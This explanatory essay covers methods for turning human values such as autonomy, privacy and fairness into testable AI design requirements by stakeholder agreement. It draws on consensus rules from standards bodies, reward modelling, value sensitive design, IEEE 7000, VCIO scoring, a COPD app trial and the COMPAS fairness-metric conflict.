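# Turning human values into AI design requirements by consensus

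## What it means to turn a value into a requirement by agreement

Organisations that build or buy AI systems usually want them to respect values such as fairness, privacy, dignity or autonomy. A value in this sense is an abstract statement of what people consider good or important, so engineers cannot build it directly. Someone first has to work out what a particular system must do to respect the value in the place where it will be used. One way is to bring together the people the system will affect and ask them to agree on an answer, which then goes to the engineers as a set of properties to build and test.

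*AI Value Alignment* (2024), a white paper by one of the World Economic Forum's expert councils, uses a hospital's diagnostic assistant as one of its main examples. The software supports diagnosis and recommends treatments, and a doctor makes the final decision. Patient autonomy is among the values it has to uphold. An engineer told only to "respect patient autonomy" would not know whether to show the explanation of a treatment to the patient alone or also to the patient's daughter, whether the daughter may enter a preference of her own, or what should happen when the two disagree. The Forum notes that in some cultures autonomy means giving the individual patient all the available information and letting them decide, while in others family members ordinarily take part. Each reading needs different permissions and consent screens, and the engineer cannot choose between them on technical grounds.

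*Patient Participation in Decision-Making During Nursing Care* contrasts two views of autonomy. On the individualist view, patients choose by their own values without interference. Feminist philosophers developed the "relational" view because nobody forms or exercises preferences in a social vacuum. A Saudi study, *Enhancing Healthcare for People with Disabilities Through Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that autonomy there may mean "independence within interdependence", a voice in the family's discussion rather than a unilateral choice. Yet one participant, a person in Riyadh with a hearing impairment, complained that health workers sometimes put their questions to the caregiver, even though the participant had AI communication aids for the appointment. This is a single remark, but it suggests that a rule such as "in Saudi hospitals, address the family" would be wrong for some Saudi patients.

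### From value to requirement

A norm is a rule for upholding a value in a given setting. For the hospital it might be "do not show results to relatives unless the patient has said yes". A design requirement is a property of the system, or of its use, that engineers can build and somebody can check, such as a consent field that starts empty and blocks the relatives' view until the patient fills it in. Value specification is the process of deriving norms from a value, then design requirements from those norms. Designers often draw this as a tree and call it a value hierarchy. Published AI principles use much the same value words, so disagreement tends to surface later, when somebody proposes a norm.

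The deployment context is the AI system's particular use, its users, the people it affects, and the institution and legal system in which it operates. Stakeholders are the people who use the system (direct stakeholders) or are affected by it without using it (indirect stakeholders). A patient who never uses the diagnostic assistant is an indirect stakeholder, even though the patient has the most to lose.

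*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a goal named Vital Signs Consent for a system that monitors people's health, and ties it to autonomy. The goal has a formal specification and applies when someone configures or calibrates the system and whenever the user updates the monitoring profile. These occasions give a tester specific cases to check, which the word "autonomy" alone does not.

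The World Economic Forum sets out the chain from value to requirement for three sectors and adds a final check that the requirement has served the value.

| | Hospital assistant | Credit scoring | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Patient autonomy | Fairness | Safety |
| Norm | Respect the patient's choices in treatment plans | Do not discriminate | Prevent accidents |
| Requirement | Tools that take the patient's input and give tailored information, with room for family involvement | Training data that reflect different groups' financial behaviour; bias audits and fairness metrics | Rigorous tests, real-time monitoring, backup mechanisms, adaptation to local driving |
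| Check | Patient satisfaction surveys; a measure of support for culturally specific decision-making | Continuing analysis of audits and metrics | Uptime figures; reviews of safety incidents |

These chains still leave decisions open. In the hospital column, the requirement leaves room for the family but doesn't specify who lets them in, so the engineer's original question remains unanswered. The credit column relies on the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. If a lender approves 40% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the ratio is 0.8, but calculating it doesn't establish whether 0.8 is acceptable. The Forum asks what threshold of bias would suffice for certifying a system as fair, and answers that validation needs "societal agreement".

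People also disagree at a higher level, about what creditworthiness means. Larsen and Dignum point out in *AI value alignment*, a summary of the white paper, that some societies link it to community trust and social standing, while others consider only individual financial behaviour. Asking an applicant's neighbours about them is therefore a proper part of the assessment on the first view but irrelevant on the second, yet a lender who does this and one who doesn't could both pass the same audit.

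People can settle values as individuals, as a firm, as a nation or, in principle, globally. This creates a difficulty, according to the Forum, because a system may be used at a different level from the one at which people settled its values. End-of-life care is an example. *When advance directives clash with family consent* (Luo, Cho and Cho, 2026) compares South Korea and mainland China on advance directives, the documents in which patients record the care they would want if they lost the capacity to decide. Under Korean law, clinicians must follow a valid directive, and relatives decide only when there is none. China has no nationwide rule that makes directives enforceable, so consent from the family or a guardian often fills the gap, although Shenzhen's medical regulations, revised in 2022, require hospitals to respect a clear written or recorded instruction that staff have noted in the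 patient's record. Even if stakeholders in Seoul agreed unanimously on how an assistant should treat relatives, the assistant could still misstate who decides in a mainland Chinese hospital.

Luo and colleagues deal with this by giving their hospital protocol three modes: one for Korea, one for Chinese localities with an enabling rule, and one for Chinese localities without such a rule. In the last mode, staff treat the directive as strong evidence and take high-risk conflicts to an ethics consultation before anyone withdraws treatment. These modes can handle differences between legal systems, but they don't help the participant in Riyadh, who disagreed with people living under the same law. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes that context can change even between individual decisions.

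### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies present their documents as the result of agreement, so they have had to define it. The usual definition comes from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces it. It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also include an effort to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

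Much then depends on the judgement of a few people. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) directives for technical committees, the committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests count as concerned. It also decides whether opposition is "sustained", meaning that an important part of those interests has maintained, in minuted meetings, a view incompatible with the committee's consensus. Opponents have a right to be heard and may appeal, but they have no veto. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve their objection but need not succeed. If a hospital used this procedure, whoever chaired the meeting would decide whether a patients' association was an important part of the concerned interests or whether its dissent could be recorded before the meeting moved on.

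Unanimity is a stricter standard than consensus, since a single objection defeats it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, requires only "rough consensus" because otherwise one person who keeps saying no could stop the work, as Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. Rough consensus also differs from majority voting. Resnick holds that a hundred people in favour and five against might not amount to rough consensus, and that five in favour and a hundred against still might, because the test is whether the group has considered and answered the objections. ISO/IEC combine consensus with voting. When there is doubt about consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating national bodies that vote may be enough. At the next stage, a draft passes if two-thirds of those bodies' votes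 are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, and the concept of sustained opposition no longer applies. An international standard therefore normally needs a chair to find that there is consensus and then a supermajority to vote for it.

According to Resnick, the word "compromise" covers two different things. One is an ordinary engineering trade-off, such as giving up some processor speed for lower power consumption. The other is compromise between people, which can mean that a tired minority gives in or that each side drops its objection to the other's proposal. If the hospital's patient representatives withdrew their complaint about relatives' access in return for the doctors withdrawing theirs about extra paperwork, everyone would agree, but neither objection would have been answered.

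Resnick advises a chair to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then to ask for the reasons. This works well for data formats but probably transfers less easily to values. Engineers can often find out whether a format fails, and the IETF's motto pairs rough consensus with "running code", so working products count for more than theoretical designs. If a patient cannot live with a daughter reading the file, nobody can test that objection by running code.

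### Averages and written constitutions

Statistical averaging needs no meeting at all, and developers of language models rely on it heavily. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these comparisons they fit a reward model, typically a language model altered so that it outputs a single score instead of text. In the usual version, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each answer *i* has a hidden score *r*ᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

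P(*i* preferred to *j*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / (exp(*r*ᵢ) + exp(*r*ⱼ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The developers fit it by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

Suppose a hundred raters compare two replies to a question about treatment. Sixty prefer the reply that addresses the patient alone, and forty prefer the one that brings in the family. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, in favour of the first. Training then pushes the language model towards that reply for everyone, unless something in the prompt distinguishes the two kinds of patient. The Bradley–Terry model treats the forty raters' choices as noise around one underlying score, though they may have been reporting a settled view, and they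 had no chance to object or give a reason. The score also has no level that means "acceptable". Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

In a model's constitution, the developer explains in ordinary language the values and behaviour it wants, and then uses the document in training. The AI company Anthropic published a new one for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models generate training material from the text, including conversations to which it is relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer explained values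 and good judgement to strict rules. They acknowledge that judgement, though it adapts better to new situations, is harder to predict and evaluate, and that violations of a clear rule are easier to identify. They want Claude to respect the user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview", but this does not settle the daughter's place in the conversation. Anthropic wrote the constitution itself, with feedback from outside experts, so a constitution need not come from consensus in the standards bodies' sense.

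### Specification, combination and correctness

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether people can specify the value, which means turning a word into something a tester can check. There is little research on this step. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies of how to move from abstract values to concrete requirements. Luo and colleagues do so for a narrow case. They turn autonomy into an order of authority, in which a verifiable directive outranks a proxy appointed by the patient, and the proxy outranks the next of kin. They add a timed search for the directive, with a target of 30 to 60 minutes in an emergency department, and fields in the electronic record that staff must complete.

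Combining differing judgements is a separate problem, because members of a group may each specify autonomy well but differently. The outcome can depend on the method used to combine them. Among the hundred raters, the reply to the patient alone wins a vote and gets the higher fitted score, but it might still fall short of consensus if the forty have an objection that nobody has answered.

A requirement that people agree on may still be wrong. A decision is legitimate when the way the group reached it gives people reason to accept it, though philosophers dispute what that takes. It is correct when it is right by some standard other than agreement. Practitioners of consensus already allow for this difference. In the IETF, Resnick says, a technical error is always a valid basis for an appeal, whatever the size of the majority.

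Luo and colleagues found the same gap when they tested their protocol on paper. Two evaluators separately worked through 12 scenarios drawn from the literature and reached the same decision in 10. They disagreed in the other two about whether refusing "mechanical ventilation" covers a short period on a ventilator after surgery, and whether "no prolonged suffering" covers a feeding tube. After the team added a three-item checklist, the evaluators agreed on all 12. Both evaluators were among the authors, who present the result as a test of the protocol's internal logic, not its clinical effectiveness. A hospital could reasonably infer that two people who know the protocol well will apply it alike, but not that the patient who refused ventilation would have wanted what they decided.

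## Design methods that lead from values to requirements

Methods for turning values into requirements mostly build on value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman introduced in 1996. Its practitioners define a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life, including fairness and protection from flooding. In the conceptual investigation, a team works out whom the technology will affect and, as *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) puts it, "what values and whose values" the design should support. In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys or experiments to learn how those people understand the values in practice. In the technical investigation, the team examines how a particular design supports or hinders those values.

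The three investigations overlap and can run in any order. A team designing the hospital assistant might list relatives among the stakeholders, interview some of them about who should hear the explanation of a treatment, and test a consent screen on a ward. If patients ticked the consent box only because a relative was watching, the team would have to return to its conceptual work to consider family pressure, which nobody had mentioned in the interviews.

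### The value hierarchy

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy, a tree of values, norms and design requirements. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) illustrates it with privacy. In one setting, stakeholders might take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. The design requirement for informed consent is then an explicit opt-in, and the one for confidentiality is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them.

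Each element in the tree exists "for the sake of" the one above it, and van de Poel distinguishes four forms of this relation. The lower element can be a means to the higher one, as an opt-in box is a means to informed consent in the hospital. It can be a goal whose achievement contributes to the higher element, as the patient's understanding of the treatment contributes to consent. It can enable the higher element without contributing to it directly, as a working phone line to an interpreter does. It can also remove an obstacle, as a rule against asking for consent soon after sedation does.

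These links give a reason for each requirement, but nobody can deduce the requirements from the value. The three norms for privacy might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting, and people who agree about privacy can still reject this way of breaking it down. Aizenberg and van den Hoven use the example of a robot that lifts patients out of bed to show what a designer can miss. The visible task is to raise the patient safely at a certain angle and speed, which an engineer can test. But when a human carer lifts the patient, the two also build a relationship, which makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take medication. Somebody who knows the ward has to judge which of these matters there, because a designer can't work it out from the word "care".

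Aizenberg and van den Hoven choose the values in advance, taking them from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Dignity is the foundation, and freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life serve it. Stakeholders then work out the norms and requirements for each use, which may go further than the law does. Aizenberg and van den Hoven chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared set of values that EU states have institutionalised, and they expect other cultures to choose differently. Their roadmap relies on this existing agreement about values, but stakeholders must still agree on norms, which is harder.

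### IEEE 7000

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) complain in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that value sensitive design never gave companies a strict process to follow. IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is meant to supply one. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group throughout, so she writes as an insider. The institute approved the standard in June 2021, after three ballots and more than a thousand comments, according to Technology and Society. IEEE SA, the institute's standards arm, also lists a version issued jointly with ISO and IEC.

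A team begins by describing the planned system, the setting in which it will operate and the people it will affect. It then asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. The first, from utilitarianism, is what benefits and harms would follow if people used the system at scale. The second, from virtue ethics, is how the system would affect people's character in the long term. The third, from duty ethics, is which personal maxims the participants want to preserve in society. Where the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question. These sessions produce a lot of material. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up listed 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits.

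The team sorts this material into core values, which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", the specific forms a core value takes. For example, a stakeholder's demand that a voice assistant's recordings not be sold is a quality of privacy. Each core value and its qualities form a cluster. Because stakeholders rarely mention everything, the team draws on law and philosophy to complete each cluster. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters.

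Each pair of core value and quality becomes an "ethical value requirement". For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that users can consent easily, based on information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. Some requirements are organisational, such as a shop having enough staff to answer the help button in its app. For technical requirements, engineers identify what could stop the system from meeting them and design a control against each threat. A numbered Value Register links every control to its value, so an auditor can trace a value to its controls or a control to its value.

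According to its published scope, the IEEE (2021) standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy, so a team that wants a numerical threshold has to choose its own.

Spiekermann and Winkler also report a small comparison relevant to whether two groups would reach the same requirements. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of value principles beforehand and named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group, which had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, named helpfulness. They conclude that lists prime people. Since the groups differed in two ways, the visit could equally explain the result, but in either case how a group prepared affected which value it put first.

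### The VCIO model and its scores

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) presents the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables) for both designing products and rating finished ones. The group brought together German researchers under the engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value, indicators are questions that show whether it meets a criterion, and observables are the graded answers. Under transparency, for example, one criterion is the documentation of data sets. One of its indicators is whether the supplier has documented where the data came from, and the possible answers range from full structured datasheets to "no".

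Here too, people have to argue for each step, because none follows logically from the one above. The group's example is a lake that everybody wants to keep healthy. People who drink from the lake judge its water by how good it is to drink, while people who fish there judge it by how well it supports fish. Both can use the phosphate level as an indicator, but a low level suits the drinkers better than the fish. They can therefore agree on the value and the indicator but disagree about which level is good.

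VDE turned the VCIO model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out its tables for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, which could support a trust label. The project group came from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, and from universities and similar bodies. VDE's procedure for such documents doesn't require all potential stakeholders to take part, so the tables reflect narrower agreement than an ISO standard would.

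Each answer has a grade from A (the best) to G, which converts to a score from 0 to 6. An assessor averages the scores under each criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a grade, then averages the criteria in the same way to grade the value. Two kinds of indicator can override the average within a criterion. A G on a negative anchor (a necessary condition) gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor (a sufficient condition) gives it an A. Assessors leave out indicators that don't apply.

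Suppose a supplier submits a hospital assistant with the following invented answers on privacy.

| Criterion | Indicator | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Does the organisation comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law? | Yes (A) | 0 |
| Protection of personal data | How anonymous are the data? (positive anchor) | Pseudonyms only (D) | 3 |
| | Can anyone extract personal data from the system? | Only with high effort (C) | 2 |
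| | What guards against attacks that infer data? | Risk analysis and countermeasures, but no access control (D) | 3 |
| Consent and information | Does the consent process present a privacy impact assessment? | In a general way (C) | 2 |
| | Can affected people who are not users see that assessment? | In a general way (C) | 2 |
| | Can they review and correct their data? | On request (B) | 1 |
| | Has anyone checked the consent process for manipulative design? | Yes, and told users the result (D) | 3 |

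Data processing gets an A. Protection averages 8/3, or 2.67, which rounds to 3, a D. Consent averages 8/4, or 2, a C. Privacy averages (0 + 3 + 2)/3, or 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the assistant gets a C for privacy. If the supplier could show that the data set contained no personal data, the positive anchor would raise protection to an A regardless of the other two answers, and privacy would rise to a B.

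A supplier that breaks the GDPR but has perfect grades on the other two criteria would score 6, 0 and 0. The average is 2, so its product would also get a C. Treating GDPR compliance as a negative anchor would not change this, because anchors have no effect above the level of the criterion. A buyer who looked only at the label could not tell this supplier's product from the law-abiding supplier's.

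In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group had argued against averaging. It regarded indicators as necessary conditions, which "cannot be set off against or substituted for each other", and recommended minimum requirements for each grade. Water quality ratings work this way, since too much phosphate lowers the rating however good the salt level is. Seven of the group's members also worked on the 2022 specification, which still adopted averages. Hauschke and Hildebrandt do let companies, users or governments set their own minimum levels. But choosing between an average and a minimum is itself a value judgement, and it can matter as much as any answer in the table.

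### A trial with an app for lung patients

The most detailed trial of these ideas with stakeholders is reported in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The trial used Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The app combines a 12-item questionnaire with readings of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature to estimate the risk of a flare-up, then gives advice ranging from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. Sending too many people to the doctor burdens the health service, but sending too few may harm patients.

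The researchers began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients. From their stories, the researchers wrote three value scenarios, short fictional accounts of dilemmas the app might cause. Three people from the researchers' own institute, chosen for their availability, then discussed the scenarios in a two-hour pilot workshop. They argued about whether the app should treat smokers differently, and one remarked that a patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". Participants found it hard to name values, so the facilitator translated their remarks into value words and checked these with them where possible. The researchers sorted the rest afterwards and ended up with ten values.

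The researchers took three of these values, patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare, into a specification workshop, which also had three participants (a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who had COPD). They had already used the literature to break each value into measurable "contributors". For autonomy, these included the patient's knowledge of the illness and adherence to therapy. Each participant chose the contributors that seemed most relevant, and the group then agreed on three, with therapy adherence representing autonomy. The group added shortness of breath, which the researchers had missed, because pain is less typical of COPD. The published account is inconsistent about lifestyle. One passage lists it among the final three, but another states that the group left it out because it overlapped with adherence.

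The group then set limits on the app's advice. Each contributor, such as pain, had a five-point scale, and participants placed coloured chips on every point to mark the advice they would accept there: green for care at home without medication, yellow for self-treatment with medication, and red for contacting a professional that day. Next, they considered combinations. In an earlier pilot, participants decided that moderate pain normally called for medication, but that a patient with the same pain who wasn't following the therapy at all should see a doctor, because the doctor could find out why. An engineer can test a rule like this by entering moderate pain and the worst adherence score and checking that the app recommends a doctor.

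It is less clear that the rule still expresses autonomy. Adherence measures whether patients follow their treatment plan. This overlaps with autonomy if autonomy includes the ability to carry out a plan, but fits badly if it means deciding for oneself. Under this rule, low adherence leads to more professional involvement. Participants could add or discard contributors, but the researchers had made the first translation from the literature before the workshop.

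In the trial, people without training in ethics carried out the method in an afternoon and produced rules specific enough to test. Some details suggest that three other people might not produce the same rules. The pilot group had worried about needless visits to the doctor, whereas the health workers preferred to be "on the safe side" and agreed that whichever contributor called for the most stringent advice should prevail. The health workers also refused to let staff shortages limit care, although pressure on healthcare was one of the three values they had been given. They said shortages were uncommon in COPD care, and one said the answer would be entirely different for cancer, where medicines run short more often. Ziegfeld and colleagues call for replication with participants who better represent the people affected.

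### One model, two systems

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, applied the VCIO model to two very different systems at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They first added a level of principles between values and criteria, creating the VPCIO model, because in their view a value describes a desirable state while a principle guides action. They kept well-being, justice and understanding as values and moved privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability down to the new level.

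The main case was a robot that looks for radiation hazards so that emergency crews needn't go in first. The other was an entertainment program that swaps faces in photographs. In the thought experiments, both systems fail the same criterion, fairness during development. The robot detects people of colour 50% of the time and other people 95% of the time. The face-swapping program gives poorer results when it swaps the faces of a person of colour and a white person.

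The same criterion worked for both systems, but the rules for combining grades had to change. For the robot, Martin and colleagues argue that failing the criterion should mean failing on justice as a whole, because a missed detection could be fatal. For the face-swapper, they find it reasonable to average the failure with other grades, provided that the supplier discloses the low grade for non-discrimination. The grade at which an anchor fails may also have to change. VDE's negative anchors fail only at G, but for the robot they consider a D on protection against attacks already unacceptable. In their invented ratings, well-being gets a B if that failure stops at the criterion and a D if it carries upward.

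The exercise is a good argument against using one scoring rule for every deployment context. It is weak evidence about agreement, since the ratings are fictional and the paper reports no workshop with stakeholders. Martin and colleagues decided for themselves that unequal face-swapping was tolerable in private entertainment. People whose faces come out worse might have set the anchor differently.

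### From the requirement to the working system

Even a requirement that everybody accepts may not produce the intended effect. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of algorithms that assign students to schools, notes that when stakeholders agree on a value and choose a technology that supports it in theory, it is still hard to predict whether the deployed system will uphold that value. Designers may have misread what people meant, or people's values may have changed since.

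Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, found little guidance on how to check that a finished system embodies the chosen values. They knew of only one study that had assessed this explicitly, and its researchers filled in the assessment themselves. For chatbots, they propose surveying the intended users. Neither the TNO trial nor the Karlsruhe study got as far as such a check. Aerial's limits remained dots on a board, and Ziegfeld and colleagues say they don't yet know how to turn such results into a mathematical model.

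### When participants still disagree

A facilitator can mistake silence about value conflicts for agreement. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), designers each developed a concept around a single value, and the researchers later found conflicts with other values that had not come up during the activity. The researchers suggest that focusing on one value may have hidden these conflicts. The TNO workshop had a similar gap because its facilitators did not steer participants towards the value conflicts that had come up in the pilot. This may partly explain why participants agreed so smoothly.

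Value sensitive design has a rule of thumb for open disagreement called value dams and flows, which *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) credits to Miller and colleagues in 2007. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) explains that a strong objection from even a small percentage of stakeholders removes an option (a dam), while a favourable reaction from a certain share is a reason to accept one (a flow). The 2021 paper connects dams with van de Poel's work because a threshold on some feature is one way to turn a value into a design requirement.

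Suppose the hospital asks a hundred patients and sets the dam at ten strong objections and the flow at fifty favourable answers. Automatic access for relatives is favoured by 55 patients, but 12 object strongly, so the option is dropped despite its majority. Access with the patient's permission is favoured by 60 and draws three strong objections, so it stays. If the hospital had set the dam at 15, both options would have survived. The rule protects minorities better than a vote does, but somebody has to choose the thresholds, and if dams remove every option, the facilitator has to start again.

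Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, object that dams and flows add up responses without considering differences in power or ethically relevant differences between groups. In the hospital, the three remaining objectors might be patients whose relatives mistreat them. They would have the strongest reason to object, but these methods would count them only as three people out of a hundred.

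The other methods mostly do not settle decisions by consensus alone. A value hierarchy shows participants where they disagree, for example over whether erasure really serves privacy, but has no rule for resolving the disagreement. Under IEEE 7000, teams rank the core values rather than trading them off. The seven criteria for ranking include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation's leaders can take responsibility for the priorities, and whether the ranking takes account of existing ethical guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler say that if stakeholders had put helpfulness above privacy in the fashion shop, a check against law and policy might have reversed the order, or at least kept privacy high enough for the system to comply. Such a check can protect people when their own group is too enthusiastic, but it also means that the stakeholders'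 agreement is not final.

The AI Ethics Impact Group leaves conflicts between values to regulators, who should rank the values for each use in negotiation with everyone affected, or to users, who can follow their own preferences. It suggests starting with the most urgent problem, or else asking which choice would keep more options open later and preserve people's ability to evaluate their own decisions. VDE's averages provide a result without any such discussion. (The mathematics of combining judgements, which comes later, shows how much can depend on the rule.)

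On TNO's gameboard, participants could put several chips on the same point of a scale. If a nurse wanted the app to advise medication and a pharmacist wanted it to advise seeing a doctor, both could have their choice included, and the app could give either advice. The rule that the most stringent advice prevails settles conflicts between symptoms, not between people. Ziegfeld and colleagues do not say what a facilitator should do when patients and health insurers want different things.

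## Fairness, dignity and justice as testable requirements

Engineers can test a system for fairness once someone has defined it, but several reasonable definitions conflict. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since roughly the same share of black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended.

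*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. Northpointe had tested for predictive parity, which holds when a high-risk rating is correct equally often in each group. ProPublica had tested for error rate balance, which holds when the groups have the same rates of false alarms and missed cases. If the groups reoffend at different rates, a program with predictive parity will normally fail error rate balance, however carefully its makers build it.

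### Why the definitions conflict

The arithmetic applies to any system that flags people, so take a lender's program that flags applicants who are likely to default. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would in fact default. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those defaulters whom the program flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are rightly flagged. Among *N* applicants, the program rightly flags *N* × *p* × TPR people, and for each of them it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the *N* × (1 − *p*) applicants who would have repaid gives the false positive rate (FPR):

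FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 30% and 10%, and the program's positive predictive value and true positive rate are both 60% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged in total | 300 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| Would repay | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

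A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the lender flags the same share of defaulters in each. But an applicant who would have repaid is nearly four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4%, but only by giving up one of the other equalities. If it kept the PPV at 60%, it would catch about 47 of group A's 300 defaulters instead of 180. If it still caught 180, it could wrongly flag only 31 people. That would require a more accurate program for group A, and the PPV there would be about 85%, against 60% in group B. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the program never flags anyone wrongly, in which case the PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

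Neither condition held for COMPAS. In the data Chouldechova analysed on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive values and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Two other research groups found similar conflicts at about the same time.

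People can dispute the base rates too. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, note that COMPAS counts a person as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years. This includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest, so part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect how the police work. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between the two criteria would be a value judgment even with perfect data. Predictive parity gives a rating the same meaning whoever receives it, whereas error rate balance makes the mistakes people suffer comparable across groups. They add that framing this as a mathematical question hides the choice from the people it affects most.

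### Asking lay people to choose

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024; not the Luo who wrote the hospital protocol) asked 18 people without an AI background to choose between fairness metrics. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The researchers used a credit-rating model based on 1,000 German credit records, which classified 76% of 200 test cases correctly. In a one-hour individual session, each participant explored eight metrics on screen, ranked their top three and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar rankings so that every team would have something to negotiate. Each team had an hour to reach a result that all its members approved, and the researchers did not intervene. One person missed the team session.

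Most participants ranked one of three metrics first. Seven chose conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates between groups only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as savings or employment. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's rating to stay the same if their record gave a different age, gender or foreign-worker status. Five chose consistency, which requires similar people to get the same rating. (Two participants ranked two metrics joint first.) Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other metric. It requires equal approval rates across groups regardless of circumstances.

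On average, participants would accept a gap of 9.28 percentage points between groups, with individual limits ranging from 0 to 30. Luo and colleagues describe these limits as stricter than American law, which they summarise as requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 between approval rates. The comparison is loose because the participants' limits apply to the difference between rates, not their ratio. If a lender approved 10% of one group and 19% of another, the nine-point gap would be within the average limit, but the ratio would be only 0.53.

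The teams negotiated in different ways. Team 1 eliminated options by majority vote until it split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It settled on the first for the system as a whole and kept the second for reviewing individual complaints. Team 2's members took turns defending their rankings, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed conditional statistical parity followed by a check on individuals, and the team included both counterfactual fairness and consistency in that check. Two members dominated Team 3's debate, and the team put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

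Every team reached agreement by combining metrics instead of choosing between them. This suggests that lay people can discuss fairness metrics, but it is weaker evidence that they settled their differences. The researchers had given the teams similar mixes of opinion, yet each team reached a different agreement. Luo and colleagues also calculated the result of a points system that gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Yet all three teams included counterfactual fairness in their agreements, and only one included consistency.

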